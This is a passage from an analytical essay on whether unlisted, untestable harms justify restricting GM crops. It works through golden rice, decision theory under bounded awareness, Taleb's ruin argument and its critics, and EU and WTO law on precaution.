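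In trials in poor countries, vitamin A capsules reduced deaths among young children by about 12% on average, according to a 2017 review. In the largest trial, with about a million Indian children, the reduction was much smaller and could have been due to chance. In a small American study, adults converted the beta-carotene in golden rice to vitamin A efficiently. A later study of Chinese children also had good results, but the journal retracted it over problems with ethical approval and consent. The rice loses beta-carotene in storage, and nobody has tested whether eating it prevents blindness or death. So the benefit is more than a mere possibility, but its size is uncertain.

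A rough calculation can show how large the unlisted harm would have to be to outweigh the benefit. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 children in a region die between the ages of six months and five years, and that golden rice prevents 3% of those deaths, a quarter of the average effect of capsules. The rice would then save 6 children in every 10,000. If young children are a tenth of the people who eat it, an unlisted illness that struck all ages equally would need to kill only 6 people in every 100,000 over the same period to cancel that benefit.

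No trial before approval could rule out a rate that low. By the rule of three, ruling it out would take 50,000 people, even if nobody died of anything else. The vitamin A evidence therefore does not prove that golden rice would do more good than harm, but it does mean that someone who would reject the rice has to explain why an unknown illness of that size is not just possible but likely enough to outweigh a benefit that has a known mechanism and some evidence from trials.

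The answer would be different in Sweden, where hardly anyone lacks vitamin A. Swedes would gain very little from the rice, so even a weak reason to avoid it might be enough.

Opponents can also apply the test of alternative causes to the benefit. Children can get vitamin A from capsules, fortified oil or sugar, and vegetables. Where these reach nearly everyone, golden rice adds little, and its supporters are in the same position as those who recommended nanotechnology for desalination. But the rice might reach families through food they already buy where capsule programmes miss many children or vegetables cost too much. People can investigate which of these is true in a particular place.

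### Is the illness as plausible without the rice?

The test of alternative causes is harder to apply to the harm, because the result depends on what people would eat instead of golden rice. Farmers replace their rice varieties from time to time, so the alternative may be another new variety from conventional breeding. That variety might also cause an illness nobody has thought of. If conventional breeding causes unforeseen illnesses as often as genetic engineering does, the argument fails the test, because it applies equally to any new rice.

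The comparison of breeding methods left this partly open. Golden rice also has an altered chemical pathway, which makes side effects more likely. But when researchers compared the composition of golden rice with that of its parent, the only difference they considered meaningful was in beta-carotene and related substances. They could not measure everything, but the result is some evidence against a broad disturbance of the plant.

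The argument is somewhat stronger if the alternative is an old variety that people have eaten for generations. Such a variety could hardly have been causing an obvious acute illness without anyone noticing, but it could have been causing a slow or subtle one, as the history of the Magnum Bonum potato suggests. So the test does not completely defeat the argument, but it leaves only a small difference between the two kinds of rice, mostly in harms that are fairly easy to notice.

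The biologist David Schubert has raised the more specific worry that plants engineered to make more beta-carotene might also produce relatives of retinoic acid, a form of vitamin A that can cause birth defects. Scientists can check this because they know which substances to look for. A critic who names a substance has turned an unlisted harm into a listed one, as in step 2 of Hansson's procedure, and deserves a measurement in response.

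Golden rice has Hansson's marks of a serious case only to a modest degree. The combination of genes is new, but beta-carotene is a familiar part of the diet. Farmers could stop planting the rice if it caused harm, although by then people might already have a slowly developing disease, and some of the added genes might have spread to nearby rice. The human body is a complex system, but every food interferes with it.

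That leaves hypothetical retrospection. Suppose a regulator in a country with widespread deficiency approves the rice, and 20 years later doctors link it to a rare disease. The regulator could defend the decision if it had tested the rice properly, started in a limited area and kept watching for illness. Now suppose it refuses, the rice proves harmless elsewhere, and children in its own country keep going blind. The regulator would find it difficult to justify the refusal to their parents by citing an illness nobody could describe. A limited, monitored release seems easier to defend than either refusing the rice or approving it without monitoring.

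### Would the same argument have banned antibiotics?

The forum participant who thought this reasoning would have stopped antibiotics gave no argument, but the history of penicillin supports the claim. When doctors began using penicillin widely in the 1940s, anyone could have said that it might cause an illness nobody had thought of, and no test could have excluded this. If a mere possibility of harm is enough to forbid something, it was enough to forbid penicillin, and millions of people would have died as a result of the ban. An argument that leads to such a conclusion must have a faulty premise.

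Hansson quotes a similar point from the bioethicist Michael King and colleagues. A newly synthesised chemical might conceivably start a chain reaction that destroys the ozone layer and all life on Earth, but they think it would be ridiculous to prohibit all chemical synthesis for that reason. Hansson adds that such a ban would stop the development of new medicines.

Critics of GM food can answer that it differs from penicillin in novelty and scale. Doctors first gave penicillin to patients who were likely to die without it, and monitored them during the days or weeks they took it. Healthy people eat a staple food every day for life, usually without monitoring, so an error could affect many more people before anyone noticed. Someone can consistently accept penicillin and still want more evidence about GM rice.

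I think this answer succeeds, but it changes the argument. The critic is no longer relying on the mere possibility of harm, which was the same in both cases, but on how many people are exposed, for how long, how much they stand to gain and how soon anyone would notice a problem. These considerations also apply to conventional foods. Kiwi fruit was new to most Europeans and Americans when it became popular in the second half of the twentieth century, and some of them turned out to be allergic to it. Few people would conclude that governments should have kept it out. The same considerations also separate one GM food from another, since people eat the whole grain of golden rice but only the refined sugar from GM beet. (Some critics argue that a loss from which a whole system could never recover should override such comparisons, which needs separate treatment.)

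### Deciding when you know that your list is incomplete

Under standard decision theory, people should list the possible outcomes and choose the action with the highest expected utility. In *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, the economists Grant and Quiggin (2012) ask what people should do when they expect the list to be incomplete, a condition the paper calls bounded awareness. A regulator cannot name the possibilities it has missed, but it can infer from surprises in earlier decisions that it has probably missed something this time too.

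Their main example is a project that a regulator can approve or reject, with or without paying for a study first. The numbers below are invented but fit the model's conditions. The project brings a benefit of 10. The regulator knows of a 20% chance of damage costing 20, so it expects a net gain of 10 − 4 = 6. It does not know that 40% of such projects have a hidden hazard that raises the cost of any damage to 200. A study costing 1 would reveal any hidden hazard.

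| What the regulator does | Result it expects from its own list | True average result |
|---|---|---|
| Approves without a study | 6 | −8.4 |
| Rejects without a study | 0 | 0 |
| Pays for a study and approves only if it reveals no hidden hazard | 5 | 2.6 |

The study is a waste of money by the regulator's calculation, because nothing on its risk list could change the decision. The regulator will pay for the study only if it follows a rule of thumb that allows for surprises.

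Grant and Quiggin consider two such rules. The strong form of the precautionary principle excludes any plan that is open to bad surprises if there is an alternative that is not. In the example, this means rejecting the project without a study, since even the study might be wasted. They consider this too conservative, and their modified form allows a risky plan if it includes a fallback that limits the loss, such as doing a study and being ready to reject the project. They prove that the modified form does better on average than the strong one if a bad surprise is less likely than not and the loss under the fallback is small enough. In the example, the chance of a surprise is 40%, and the average result is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 1 = 2.6.

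The proof is sound, but two of its assumptions matter a great deal for food. The first is that the study always reveals the hazard. Feeding trials would miss most of the slow or rare harms that worry people, so paying for one might leave the regulator nearly as ignorant as before. The second is that there is a secure alternative, by which Grant and Quiggin mean one that is well understood, not necessarily harmless. They quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who objected that because every option carries some risk, a strong precautionary principle forbids them all and "leads in no direction at all". Grant and Quiggin accept that this can happen when no option is secure. Continuing with ordinary rice may qualify as secure even though children go blind, but then the harm that golden rice could prevent has to count as part of its benefit.

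They also use the model to explain why developers should carry the burden of proof. Suppose the developer keeps the profit from a project while the public bears any damage. If the regulator approves projects unless someone shows they are harmful, the developer has no reason to pay for a study, because it could only lead to a rejection. If the regulator rejects projects that nobody has studied, the developer will pay for a study when the likely profit is large enough. This seems a good argument for making seed companies run tests, provided the tests can detect harm.

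### What is a surprise worth?

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson study a similar problem, which they call limited awareness. Their example is an Australian conservationist in the 1920s who is deciding whether to release a moth that may eat prickly pear, an invasive cactus she wants to get rid of. She considers whether the moth will eat the cactus but not whether it might become a pest itself. The moth destroyed the cactus and the release turned out well, but some of Australia's other releases of animals to control pests did not.

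Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, argue that people can still make rational choices in such cases. They add a column headed "??" to the table of possible outcomes, which is the catch-all again, and suggest a way to give it a value. The decision-maker should imagine knowing about the missing possibilities while being otherwise unchanged, and ask how they would then rate the outcome. Since they cannot know this for certain, they should take an average of the ratings they might give, weighted by how likely each one is:

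value of "??" now = Σ (probability of a future rating × that rating)

Suppose a regulator thinks that if a new rice surprises people, there is an 80% chance the surprise will not matter, a 15% chance the regulator will rate it at −10, and a 5% chance the regulator will rate it at +10. The expected value of a surprise is then −1.5 + 0.5 = −1, which the regulator multiplies by the probability of a surprise.

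This simple version of the formula assumes that the regulator is sure to learn more, that nothing else about its judgement will change, and that learning more will not alter the probabilities of the events in the table. Choosing the weights is a larger difficulty. Steele and Stefánsson would take them from experience with similar decisions. They compare Grant and Quiggin's approach to Murphy's law, because it treats the unexpected as always bad, and they think people can often be more precise. For instance, surprises after a change of career may be moderately good or moderately bad. But to apply this to GM rice, the regulator must again decide which earlier cases count as similar.

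The method can also show what a person's choice implies about their values. Suppose a critic agrees that golden rice is better than ordinary rice by 6 units if nothing unlisted happens, but thinks there is a 2% chance that something will. To reject the rice because of that chance, the critic must rate the unlisted outcome below −294 units, since 0.98 × 6 = 0.02 × 294. The critic may think it is that bad, but others can now ask why.

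Barnard and Salmon doubted that anyone could use a catch-all in calculations like these, because nobody knows what it predicts. Many philosophers have concluded that standard Bayesian theory must be amended to handle new possibilities. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that the theory can handle them as it is, by treating a new possibility as a finer division of what people already believed. Even if this is right, the theory only tells people how to keep their beliefs consistent, so two regulators could follow it perfectly and still assign very different probabilities to the same surprise.

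### Should ignorance widen the questions?

Some researchers think putting a number on "something else" is the wrong response to ignorance. The British sociologist Brian Wynne (2019), in *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding the PP*, distinguishes risk from uncertainty much as Knight did and adds three more conditions. In ignorance, people do not know some of the important effects, so they do not know which questions to ask. Indeterminacy means the real world is too complex to control and may not match the limited conditions in which scientists did their tests. Ambiguity means people disagree about what the issue is. Wynne complains that officials usually reduce all of these to risk, and that when they do admit uncertainty, they assume more research will soon bring it under control.

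Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, makes a similar distinction. He argues that if regulators cannot list a product's harms, they should examine a wider range of options and consult people with different knowledge and values. They should also ask what the product is for, who benefits and whether something else would serve the same purpose. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Precautionary principle*, the Wingspread statement, an influential 1998 declaration on precaution, likewise implies that decision-makers should consider a reasonable range of alternatives, including doing nothing, and should decide openly.

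For golden rice, this would mean comparing it with capsules, fortified food and vegetable gardens, and asking families whether they would eat yellow rice. That is useful because the benefit depends on the alternatives. A crop's purpose affects how much unknown risk is worth accepting, though not how poisonous the crop is. People might reasonably accept more risk for a rice that could prevent blindness than for an apple that stays white after slicing.

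A wider inquiry also has drawbacks. Children remain deficient while it continues, and the alternatives have unlisted hazards too. Regulators would need to apply the same inquiry to conventional products or explain why they don't.

### How much evidence should precaution require?

Hansson (2016), in *How to be Cautious but Open to Learning*, argues that protective measures should target dangers for which there is credible, even if inconclusive, scientific evidence. *Precautionary measures in need of an update* (2017), a summary from the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences, explains that a scientifically credible suspicion is enough but a guess without scientific support is not. Regulators should tighten the measures if the danger proves greater than they first thought, and relax them if it proves smaller. Hansson thinks most laws on GM crops fail this requirement because they still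 use outdated criteria to identify risky products, although biologists now have better ways to tell which breeding projects might cause problems.

The earlier paper *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, by Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, similarly defended the principle against the charge that it would forbid everything. It proposed specifying how much scientific evidence the principle requires.

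The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* makes the opposite complaint, that some scientists overlook their own ignorance and wait for very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm. Hansson does not ask for very strong evidence, so the two positions are partly compatible. They conflict over harms that nobody has thought of, because there can be no direct evidence about a particular harm before someone suspects it. If precaution always required such evidence, unlisted harms could never justify it.

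Hansson's own marks of a serious case suggest a solution. Scientists can have evidence that a certain kind of project tends to bring surprises, even if they cannot predict the next one. Such evidence is a credible reason for caution. For example, a plant with a redesigned metabolism deserves more scrutiny than one with a single familiar protein added, however each was produced. Later experience with similar plants can strengthen or weaken that reason.

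Governments find it hard to relax a precaution. In July 1974, soon after the first successful recombinant DNA experiments, scientists voluntarily suspended some of this work. They agreed in February 1975 that the dangers were manageable and resumed it with safeguards. But Hansson notes that some activists still describe genetic modification as a new technology with largely unknown effects. He also describes how many countries banned men who have sex with men from ever giving blood, to keep HIV out of transfusions in the early 1980s. Better blood tests later made a lifetime ban unnecessary, since a waiting period was enough to cover recent infections that the tests might miss. Many countries kept the ban anyway, which worsened the donor shortage. A regulator that restricts a GM crop because of unlisted harms could reduce this problem by stating at the start what evidence would lead it to lift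 the restriction and when it will next review that evidence.

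## Does a risk of irreversible ruin justify banning GM crops?

Someone who weighs a new crop's benefits against its possible harms assumes that people could survive a mistake and correct it. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that with GM crops they might not be able to. Nassim Nicholas Taleb is a former trader who became famous for *The Black Swan*, a book about rare and extreme events. His co-authors are the philosopher Rupert Read, the mathematician Raphael Douady, and Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam, who study complex systems. They compare the danger to that of a gambler who loses his whole fortune and cannot return to the table. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

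1. Nobody can recover from ruin. Its harm lasts forever, so no finite benefit can make up for any chance of it.
2. Small risks of ruin add up. Anyone who keeps taking them will eventually be ruined.
3. A past without disaster proves little, because by the time there is evidence of ruin, it is too late.
4. GM crops spread and cross with wild plants, and nearly everyone eats them, so their risk is systemic: one error could affect the whole world.
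5. The burden of proof therefore lies with the makers of GM crops, and nobody should grow the crops without "scientific near-certainty" that they are safe.

Taleb and colleagues apply this rule only to harm that could be both irreversible and worldwide. They exempt vaccines and limited use of antibiotics, which mostly answers the complaint that the rule would have banned penicillin. Their argument doesn't require anyone to specify the harm, so it suits people who worry about harms that nobody has listed.

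Taleb and colleagues treat nuclear power differently from GM crops because radioactive material does not multiply, whereas a GM plant makes pollen and seeds, so a small release might grow. A reactor accident can do enormous damage, but mostly in one region, and researchers have studied the risks for decades. Taleb and colleagues would therefore let governments weigh costs and benefits for small amounts of nuclear power, and would apply their rule only if there were enough of it to make the threat more than local. Taleb disclosed that an American nuclear industry association had paid him to lecture on risk.

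Tagliabue (2015), in *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole*, a letter to *Nature Biotechnology*, calls the comparison bewildering and complains that it treats "nuclear holocaust" as a local risk. That complaint is unfair, since the paper being criticized discusses power stations, not weapons. The distinction between damage that stays local and damage that spreads is a good one, but it is less clear that damage from GM crops would spread.

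### How small risks add up

If each exposure carries the same probability p of ruin, independently of the others, the chance of ruin in n exposures is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Taleb and colleagues give the example of a one-in-10,000 risk of ruin per exposure. After 10,000 exposures, the chance of ruin is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. They conclude that people should treat any real risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

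The arithmetic is correct, and it is a good reason not to judge each risk separately. If each of 500 new GM crops had a one in 10,000 chance of ending civilisation, the total chance would be about 5%, which no government should accept. But the paper uses one in 10,000 only as an illustration and does not derive it from anything about crops.

The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same with each exposure. In the table below, the risk always starts at one in 10,000. In the third column, it falls to half that on the second exposure, a third on the third, and so on. In the last column, it halves after each exposure.

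| Exposures | Chance of ruin if the risk stays constant | If it falls to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … | If it halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% | 0.12% | 0.02% |

The total chance of ruin cannot exceed the sum of the separate risks. If the risk halves each time, that sum never exceeds two in 10,000, however many exposures there are. In the third column the sum has no upper limit, so ruin is certain in the very long run, but the chance would reach 63% only after a number of exposures more than 4,000 digits long.

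The risk from each new crop may fall because people learn from earlier crops, or because the exposures are not independent. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that moving genes between species can cause ruin, and that if it can, one of the first few crops will do it. The total risk then stays at one in 10,000 even if breeders release a million crops. The risk from each new crop could also rise if engineers attempt more ambitious changes. *Genetic Engineering and Human Mental Ecology*, a 2017 journal article, accepts that continued releases make a large-scale disaster much more likely, but whether they do depends on which of these assumptions is right.

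The neurologist Steven Novella, in The NESS's *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), objects that introducing GM crops is like falling one foot many times, which does not add up to a fall from 100 feet. The analogy works for damage but not for probability. Bruises from small falls heal, but if every small fall carries a slight chance of a broken neck, those chances add up. To answer the argument, Novella would have to show that a single GM crop has practically no chance of causing ruin.

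### What does a safe record prove?

Supporters of GM crops often point out that nothing terrible has happened so far. Taleb and colleagues call this argument the Russian roulette fallacy, because surviving one round does not show that the game is safe.

How much a safe record proves depends on how often the hazard would cause harm. Suppose a revolver is equally likely to be empty or to have one bullet in its six chambers, and someone points it at a wall, then repeatedly spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger. After one click, the chance that the gun is loaded falls only from 50% to 45%. After 20 clicks, it is about 2.5%. But if a loaded gun fired only once in 10,000 tries, 20 clicks would hardly change the odds.

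The paper is right about GM crops on this point. Thirty years without ruin are compatible, by the rule of three, with a risk as high as 10% a year, so the record alone cannot show that the risk is tiny. But the same is true of every other recent practice, including mutation breeding.

Taleb and colleagues exempt nature because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because anyone alive to check the record would find that the Earth had survived, however dangerous its history had been. In *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper* (Conjectures and Refutations), Alan Forrester adds that evolution does not limit how much harm a species can do, citing the Black Death, which killed 30% to 60% of Europe's population. Taleb and colleagues acknowledge that mass extinctions happen, but say they are millions of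 years apart.

### What follows if the loss is infinite?

Taleb and colleagues measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts. Since ruin lasts forever, they count it as infinite. An action with a benefit b and a probability p of ruin then has the expected value

(1 − p) × b − p × ∞ = −∞

for any p above zero. A one in ten chance of ruin is therefore exactly as bad as one in a trillion. If a developer made a crop a billion times safer, the result would not change unless the risk became exactly zero.

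This also applies to not growing GM crops. A world without them could lose its food supply to a new plant disease, and there is a tiny chance that a GM crop would have prevented that loss. Both options then have a value of −∞, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer either.

The paper answers the charge of paralysis by arguing that crossing the road cannot cause human extinction. LSE's *Risky Business*, which Read co-wrote, similarly notes that the harm from being run over has an upper limit. This answer works for roads but not for agriculture, because the alternative to GM maize is usually other maize grown in the same fields. In *GMOs and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), the economist Jayson Lusk endorses a comparison of the paper's argument to an experiment without a control group, because the argument assumes that the world is safer without GM crops.

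Read later argued in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* that staying at home forever would not be cautious either, because lack of exercise is also dangerous, and that people should therefore ask what is cautious "on balance". That is sensible, but it requires comparing the risks of both options, which is impossible if the losses are infinite.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) agrees with Taleb that risks that could hit everyone at once should be treated differently from risks like car crashes. One of his readers added that if the costs of GM crops can be infinite, the benefits might be infinite or very large too. By the paper's measure, any small gain that lasted forever would be infinite. Tagliabue, in Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb's Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped "GMO" pseudo-category*, mentions a genetic modification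 that could help restore the American chestnut, which an Asian fungus nearly wiped out. That benefit would be infinite if the trees came back for good.

Some of Gelman's readers compared the argument to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward in heaven justifies believing in God, however unlikely God's existence is. On a project page also called *The Precautionary Principle*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues deny any connection. Their aim is different, but they also multiply a small probability by infinity.

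An enormous but finite loss can justify great caution, and its probability still affects the decision. Novella would accept a one in a trillion chance of destroying the Earth to run a hypothetical fusion experiment that could provide cheap, clean energy. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, the expected loss is 0.008 deaths. If the disaster also prevented 100 trillion future lives, the expected loss would be about 100 lives, which might still be worth it. At a risk of one in a million, it would be about 100 million lives.

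### Can ruin simply come first?

Some philosophers avoid infinite values by choosing the option with the lowest chance of catastrophe and considering other benefits only to break ties. A high risk of ruin then no longer ties with a low one. Steel and Bartha's *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle* (2023) extends this approach to cases with several possible catastrophes and works out how to divide resources among them.

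But taken literally, this rule would make people give up any benefit, however large, to reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion. It also needs a line between a catastrophe and a loss that is merely terrible, although outcomes on either side of the line may hardly differ. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, argues that every version of the approach either allows people to choose in circles, paralyses them, or gives extreme importance to the smallest possible difference in value.

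People who reject such rankings have difficulties too. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, discuss theories that are "reckless" or "timid" about long shots with enormous payoffs. Reckless theories have well-known problems with infinite payoffs, while timid ones tend to require implausibly extreme risk aversion. Nobody has a fully satisfactory rule for tiny chances of enormous losses, so it would be unfair to dismiss the ruin argument just because its decision rule has odd consequences. But even if we put avoiding ruin first, we still have to find out whether GM crops make ruin more likely.

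### Can probability theory settle it without biology?

The biologist Trevor Charles reviewed the paper in 2014 and asked what mechanisms could turn a local harm into a global one. In *Response to review by Trevor Charles*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) answered with examples from other systems. Bankruptcies cause more bankruptcies, overloaded power stations overload others, and diseases pass from person to person. They argued that the mechanisms differ, but in each case harm spreads through connected parts. These examples show that connected systems can fail, but they don't explain how a GM crop would cause such a failure.

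Taleb and colleagues also told Charles that many of the citations he wanted were irrelevant because of what they call the carpenter fallacy. Carpenters help build roulette wheels, but people who want to understand a long series of bets ask a probabilist. They think probabilists are also the right people to ask about the risk of GM crops.

Gelman liked the comparison, but one of his readers pointed out that a carpenter could help if the wheel might be crooked. This objection seems decisive, because a probabilist can calculate what happens after 10,000 spins only once somebody has supplied the odds of one spin. The odds for a fair wheel follow from the number of pockets, but the odds of harm from a GM crop depend on how the plant grows, reproduces and affects those who eat it. Taleb and colleagues say that scientists can tell whether a risk is systemic by studying how the system is connected,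 but that also requires biology, such as knowing that soybean plants mostly pollinate themselves and have no wild relatives in the Americas to cross with.

The paper distinguishes thin-tailed risks, in which no single event matters much to the total, from fat-tailed ones, in which one event can outweigh all the others. Human weight is thin-tailed, while wealth is fat-tailed because one person can own more than the poorest two billion. According to the authors' reply, *Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle*, the mathematician Adam Merberg disputed their claim that the largest event dominates the sum.

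That claim is correct only if the total turns out to be extraordinarily large, in which case a single huge event is the likely reason. A footnote in the reply explains that this was the intended meaning. Without that condition, the claim can be false. Suppose the chance that an event exceeds size x is 1/(x + 1)², which is a fat-tailed distribution with an average of 1. The sum of 10,000 such events is about 10,000, but the largest is typically only around 100, or 1% of the total. With a million events, it is about 0.1%. The reply says that the ratio does not change over time, but in this example it falls as the number of events grows.

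Merberg also objected that the paper's definition of fragility depends on the units. Taleb and colleagues call something fragile if one large shock harms it more than many small ones of the same total size, like a coffee cup that survives thousands of tremors but not one big earthquake. But each step on the magnitude scale means about 32 times as much energy, so damage proportional to energy rises ever more steeply when plotted against magnitude. The reply correctly shows that the expected damage is the same in either unit if the probabilities are also converted, but the shape of the curve still depends on the unit. Neither dispute matters much for GM crops, since no theorem can show that their harms are fat-tailed.

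Other critics say that nobody has disproved the existence of the Loch Ness monster either. Taleb and colleagues answer that their rule would not apply even if the monster existed, because it could harm people only in Loch Ness. But that answer fails if critics imagine a monster that could destroy the world. Read's later article gives a better answer by requiring science to indicate "a real (not merely a 'logical') possibility" of a very large harm. By that standard, someone who wants to ban GM crops needs scientific evidence for a possible route to ruin.

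### Could GM food ruin humanity?

The paper argues that the health risk is systemic because everyone eats GM food. In 2014, almost 90% of American maize and 94% of soybeans were GM. This is a good reason to worry, because a single mistake could affect hundreds of millions of people. Tagliabue replies that oil or starch from GM maize is the same as from any other maize, but that does not apply to people who eat the whole grain.

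Even a harm that reached everyone would not necessarily cause ruin. A food could end humanity only if it killed or sterilised nearly everyone, including people who hardly eat it, before anyone noticed and stopped growing it. A fast poison would make some people ill while others still had time to avoid it. If the food caused cancer in old age, it could kill millions, but people would already have had children.

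Trans fat, which the paper cites as a failure of expert judgement, shows the difference between widespread harm and irreversible ruin. Manufacturers put it in processed food around the world for decades before researchers understood how much it contributed to heart disease. The World Health Organization has attributed up to 500,000 deaths a year to it. The harm was slow to attract attention, which supports critics who worry about subtle effects of food. But governments could still ban trans fat, and humanity was never at risk.

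When Charles said that human feeding studies lacked a hypothesis, Taleb and colleagues suggested several, including weedkiller residues, Bt protein in people's blood, other new proteins and disrupted gene regulation. Researchers can test these, but none is a plausible route to extinction. The Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb's odd views on GMOs* similarly argues that none of the studies Taleb and colleagues cite points to ruin as their paper defines it. Taleb and colleagues told Charles that "we do not need evidence of harm" because their rule covers ruin that has not yet left any evidence. But they still need a reason to think that ruin, and not just harm, is possible.

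### Could GM crops ruin nature?

The ecological argument is stronger because living things can reproduce without human help. Taleb and colleagues told Charles that GM plants have already escaped from fields, and cited a 2013 atlas of such cases. Tagliabue says that no plant, GM or not, can spread uncontrollably across the planet. Both claims may be right, since a plant can survive outside a field without spreading uncontrollably.

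In Quillette's *Should We Be Worried About GMOs?* (2017), SJ Beard and Polfer explain why many engineered traits would disappear in the wild. Bacteria that make insulin for people divide more slowly because the insulin does nothing for them, so wild bacteria outcompete them. Crops with bigger or sweeter fruit often reproduce less successfully too. Oxitec's GM mosquitoes carry a gene that kills most of their offspring before adulthood, so the gene cannot last unless more of the mosquitoes are released.

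But selection does not remove every engineered trait. Resistance to insects or disease could help a wild plant, as Beard and Polfer acknowledge. Engineers can also build gene drives, which pass a gene to almost all of an organism's offspring and can spread it even if it somewhat harms them. Ordinary GM food crops do not contain gene drives, but an organism that did would be a much better fit than GM maize for the paper's description of a risk that nobody can contain.

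Charles also asked about the paper's claim that long evolutionary testing limits the damage from invasive species. Taleb and colleagues replied that an invasive species is at least safe in the ecosystem where it evolved, while no ecosystem evolved alongside GM organisms. However, a maize plant with one added gene is still mostly maize, and people already grow maize far from where it evolved. Novella considers invasive species far riskier than GM crops and says that even they do not make ecosystems collapse, because a new balance develops. That is true of most ecosystems, but some species still die out, which is irreversible.

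The paper uses "ruin" mainly to mean the end of humanity or of all life, but it also includes the extinction of a single species and the loss of "an irreplaceable aspect of a system". A GM plant could plausibly displace a rare wild relative. But people do not treat every such loss as infinite, since they accept some risk of one when they build roads. A risk of ending all life might justify the paper's extreme rule, but nobody has shown how a GM crop could cause that.

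### The gene or the monoculture?

The most concrete route to global disaster is famine. According to Parrott Lab, a plant breeding group that rejects the paper, the paper's scenario is that a GM trait makes a crop so attractive that farmers all over the world grow it as a monoculture, and then a new disease destroys it and people starve. The paper illustrates the danger of monoculture with the Irish potato famine of the 1840s.

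Conventional breeding produced those Irish potatoes, and it also produced Q124, a sugarcane variety that Beard and Polfer describe. Q124 resisted a fungal disease called orange rust and did so well that it made up 85% of the cane in Central Queensland. In 2000, a new strain of the fungus overcame its resistance and caused the most expensive disaster in the industry's history. A ban on GM crops would not have prevented either loss.

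Charles complained that the paper confused monoculture with genetic engineering. Taleb and colleagues replied that they had listed the two separately. They said that conventional monocultures are also a systemic risk and that farmers should replace them with more varied crops. They also argued that GM crops have encouraged monoculture. Tagliabue denies that the two are necessarily linked, because breeders cross a GM trait into dozens or hundreds of local varieties.

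Tagliabue's point is only partly reassuring, because varieties that look different can share a weakness. In 1970, a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop because conventional breeding had given most of the hybrids the same genetic component, which made them vulnerable. A popular GM trait could cause a similar problem if the inserted DNA or the protein it makes had a hidden defect. But the risk depends on how many plants share the defect, not on whether breeders or engineers introduced it.

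Taleb and colleagues' argument justifies singling out GM crops only if genetic engineering itself adds a large risk. They contrast "bottom-up" breeding, in which small changes spread slowly and people discard bad ones, with "top-down" engineering, which puts a new combination of genes into use quickly. Slow spread does give people more time to notice problems. But modern breeders can also release a new variety over a large area within a few years, and GM developers test and discard many plants before they sell one.

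Tagliabue asks why anyone should fear the GM potato Amflora but not a potato that lacks the same type of starch because of mutation breeding. The question is harder to avoid because the National Research Council's 2004 ranking of breeding methods put mutation breeding at the top for unintended genetic changes. In their reply to Charles, Taleb and colleagues point out that genetic engineering holds three of the ranking's four highest places. They say they may not accept its exact order, because mutations usually change single DNA letters, while a gene from a distant species immediately affects how the plant works. Read adds, in an essay also called *The Precautionary Principle*, that opponents of GM crops need not support breeding with radiation. This position is consistent, but it would extend the ban to thousands of existing varieties.

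Beard and Polfer conclude that precaution aimed at GM crops goes both too far and not far enough. They think regulators should ask what role any new organism might play in wider systems and how people would cultivate it. For a new sugarcane, a regulator could ask how much of a region's crop would depend on the same resistance gene and whether farmers would have other varieties ready if it failed. In Queensland, such a review could have limited the planting of Q124 even if nobody had predicted the new strain of rust.

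## What have law and safety practice done about harms that cannot be tested for?

Limiting how much of a region's sugarcane can share one resistance gene protects farmers against diseases that nobody has predicted. Engineers and public health officials use several other measures that work even when nobody has identified the hazard. Judges have had more trouble with unlisted harms, because they decide cases on evidence and there is no direct evidence about a harm that nobody has thought of. In most of the leading cases, they have let governments require tests before a product is sold, but have not let them refuse a product just because no test can rule out every harm.

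### Two versions of precaution

Governments agreed on the best-known version of the precautionary principle in Principle 15 of the UN Conference on Environment and Development's *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A government may still decline to act because a measure costs too much or because it sees no serious threat.

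The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) extended the idea to human, animal and plant health. It also lowered the threshold from serious or irreversible damage to reasonable grounds for concern that a product may not meet the EU's chosen level of protection. The Commission also attached more conditions. Measures should be proportionate and "must not aim at zero risk". Officials should treat comparable cases alike, consider the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting, and review their decisions as the science develops.

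Officials must identify potentially dangerous effects before they invoke the precautionary principle. This is the most important condition for unlisted harms because, taken literally, it excludes any harm that nobody has thought of.

However, the Commission described one way to guard against such harms, which is to require approval before sale, as EU law does for GM food. Such a law treats every product it covers as dangerous until the company has done the scientific work to show that it is safe, even if nobody suspects a particular hazard. The Commission added that governments cannot make this reversed burden of proof a general rule for all products.

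### What do courts do with the doubt that always remains?

The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which hears appeals in trade disputes, addressed this doubt in 1998. The United States and Canada had challenged the EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. Under WTO rules, a country must base such a ban on a risk assessment. The Appellate Body held that "theoretical uncertainty", the uncertainty that always remains because science can never show that a substance will never harm anyone, is not the kind of risk a country has to assess. Under this ruling, the complaint that "we can never look enough" cannot justify a trade ban.

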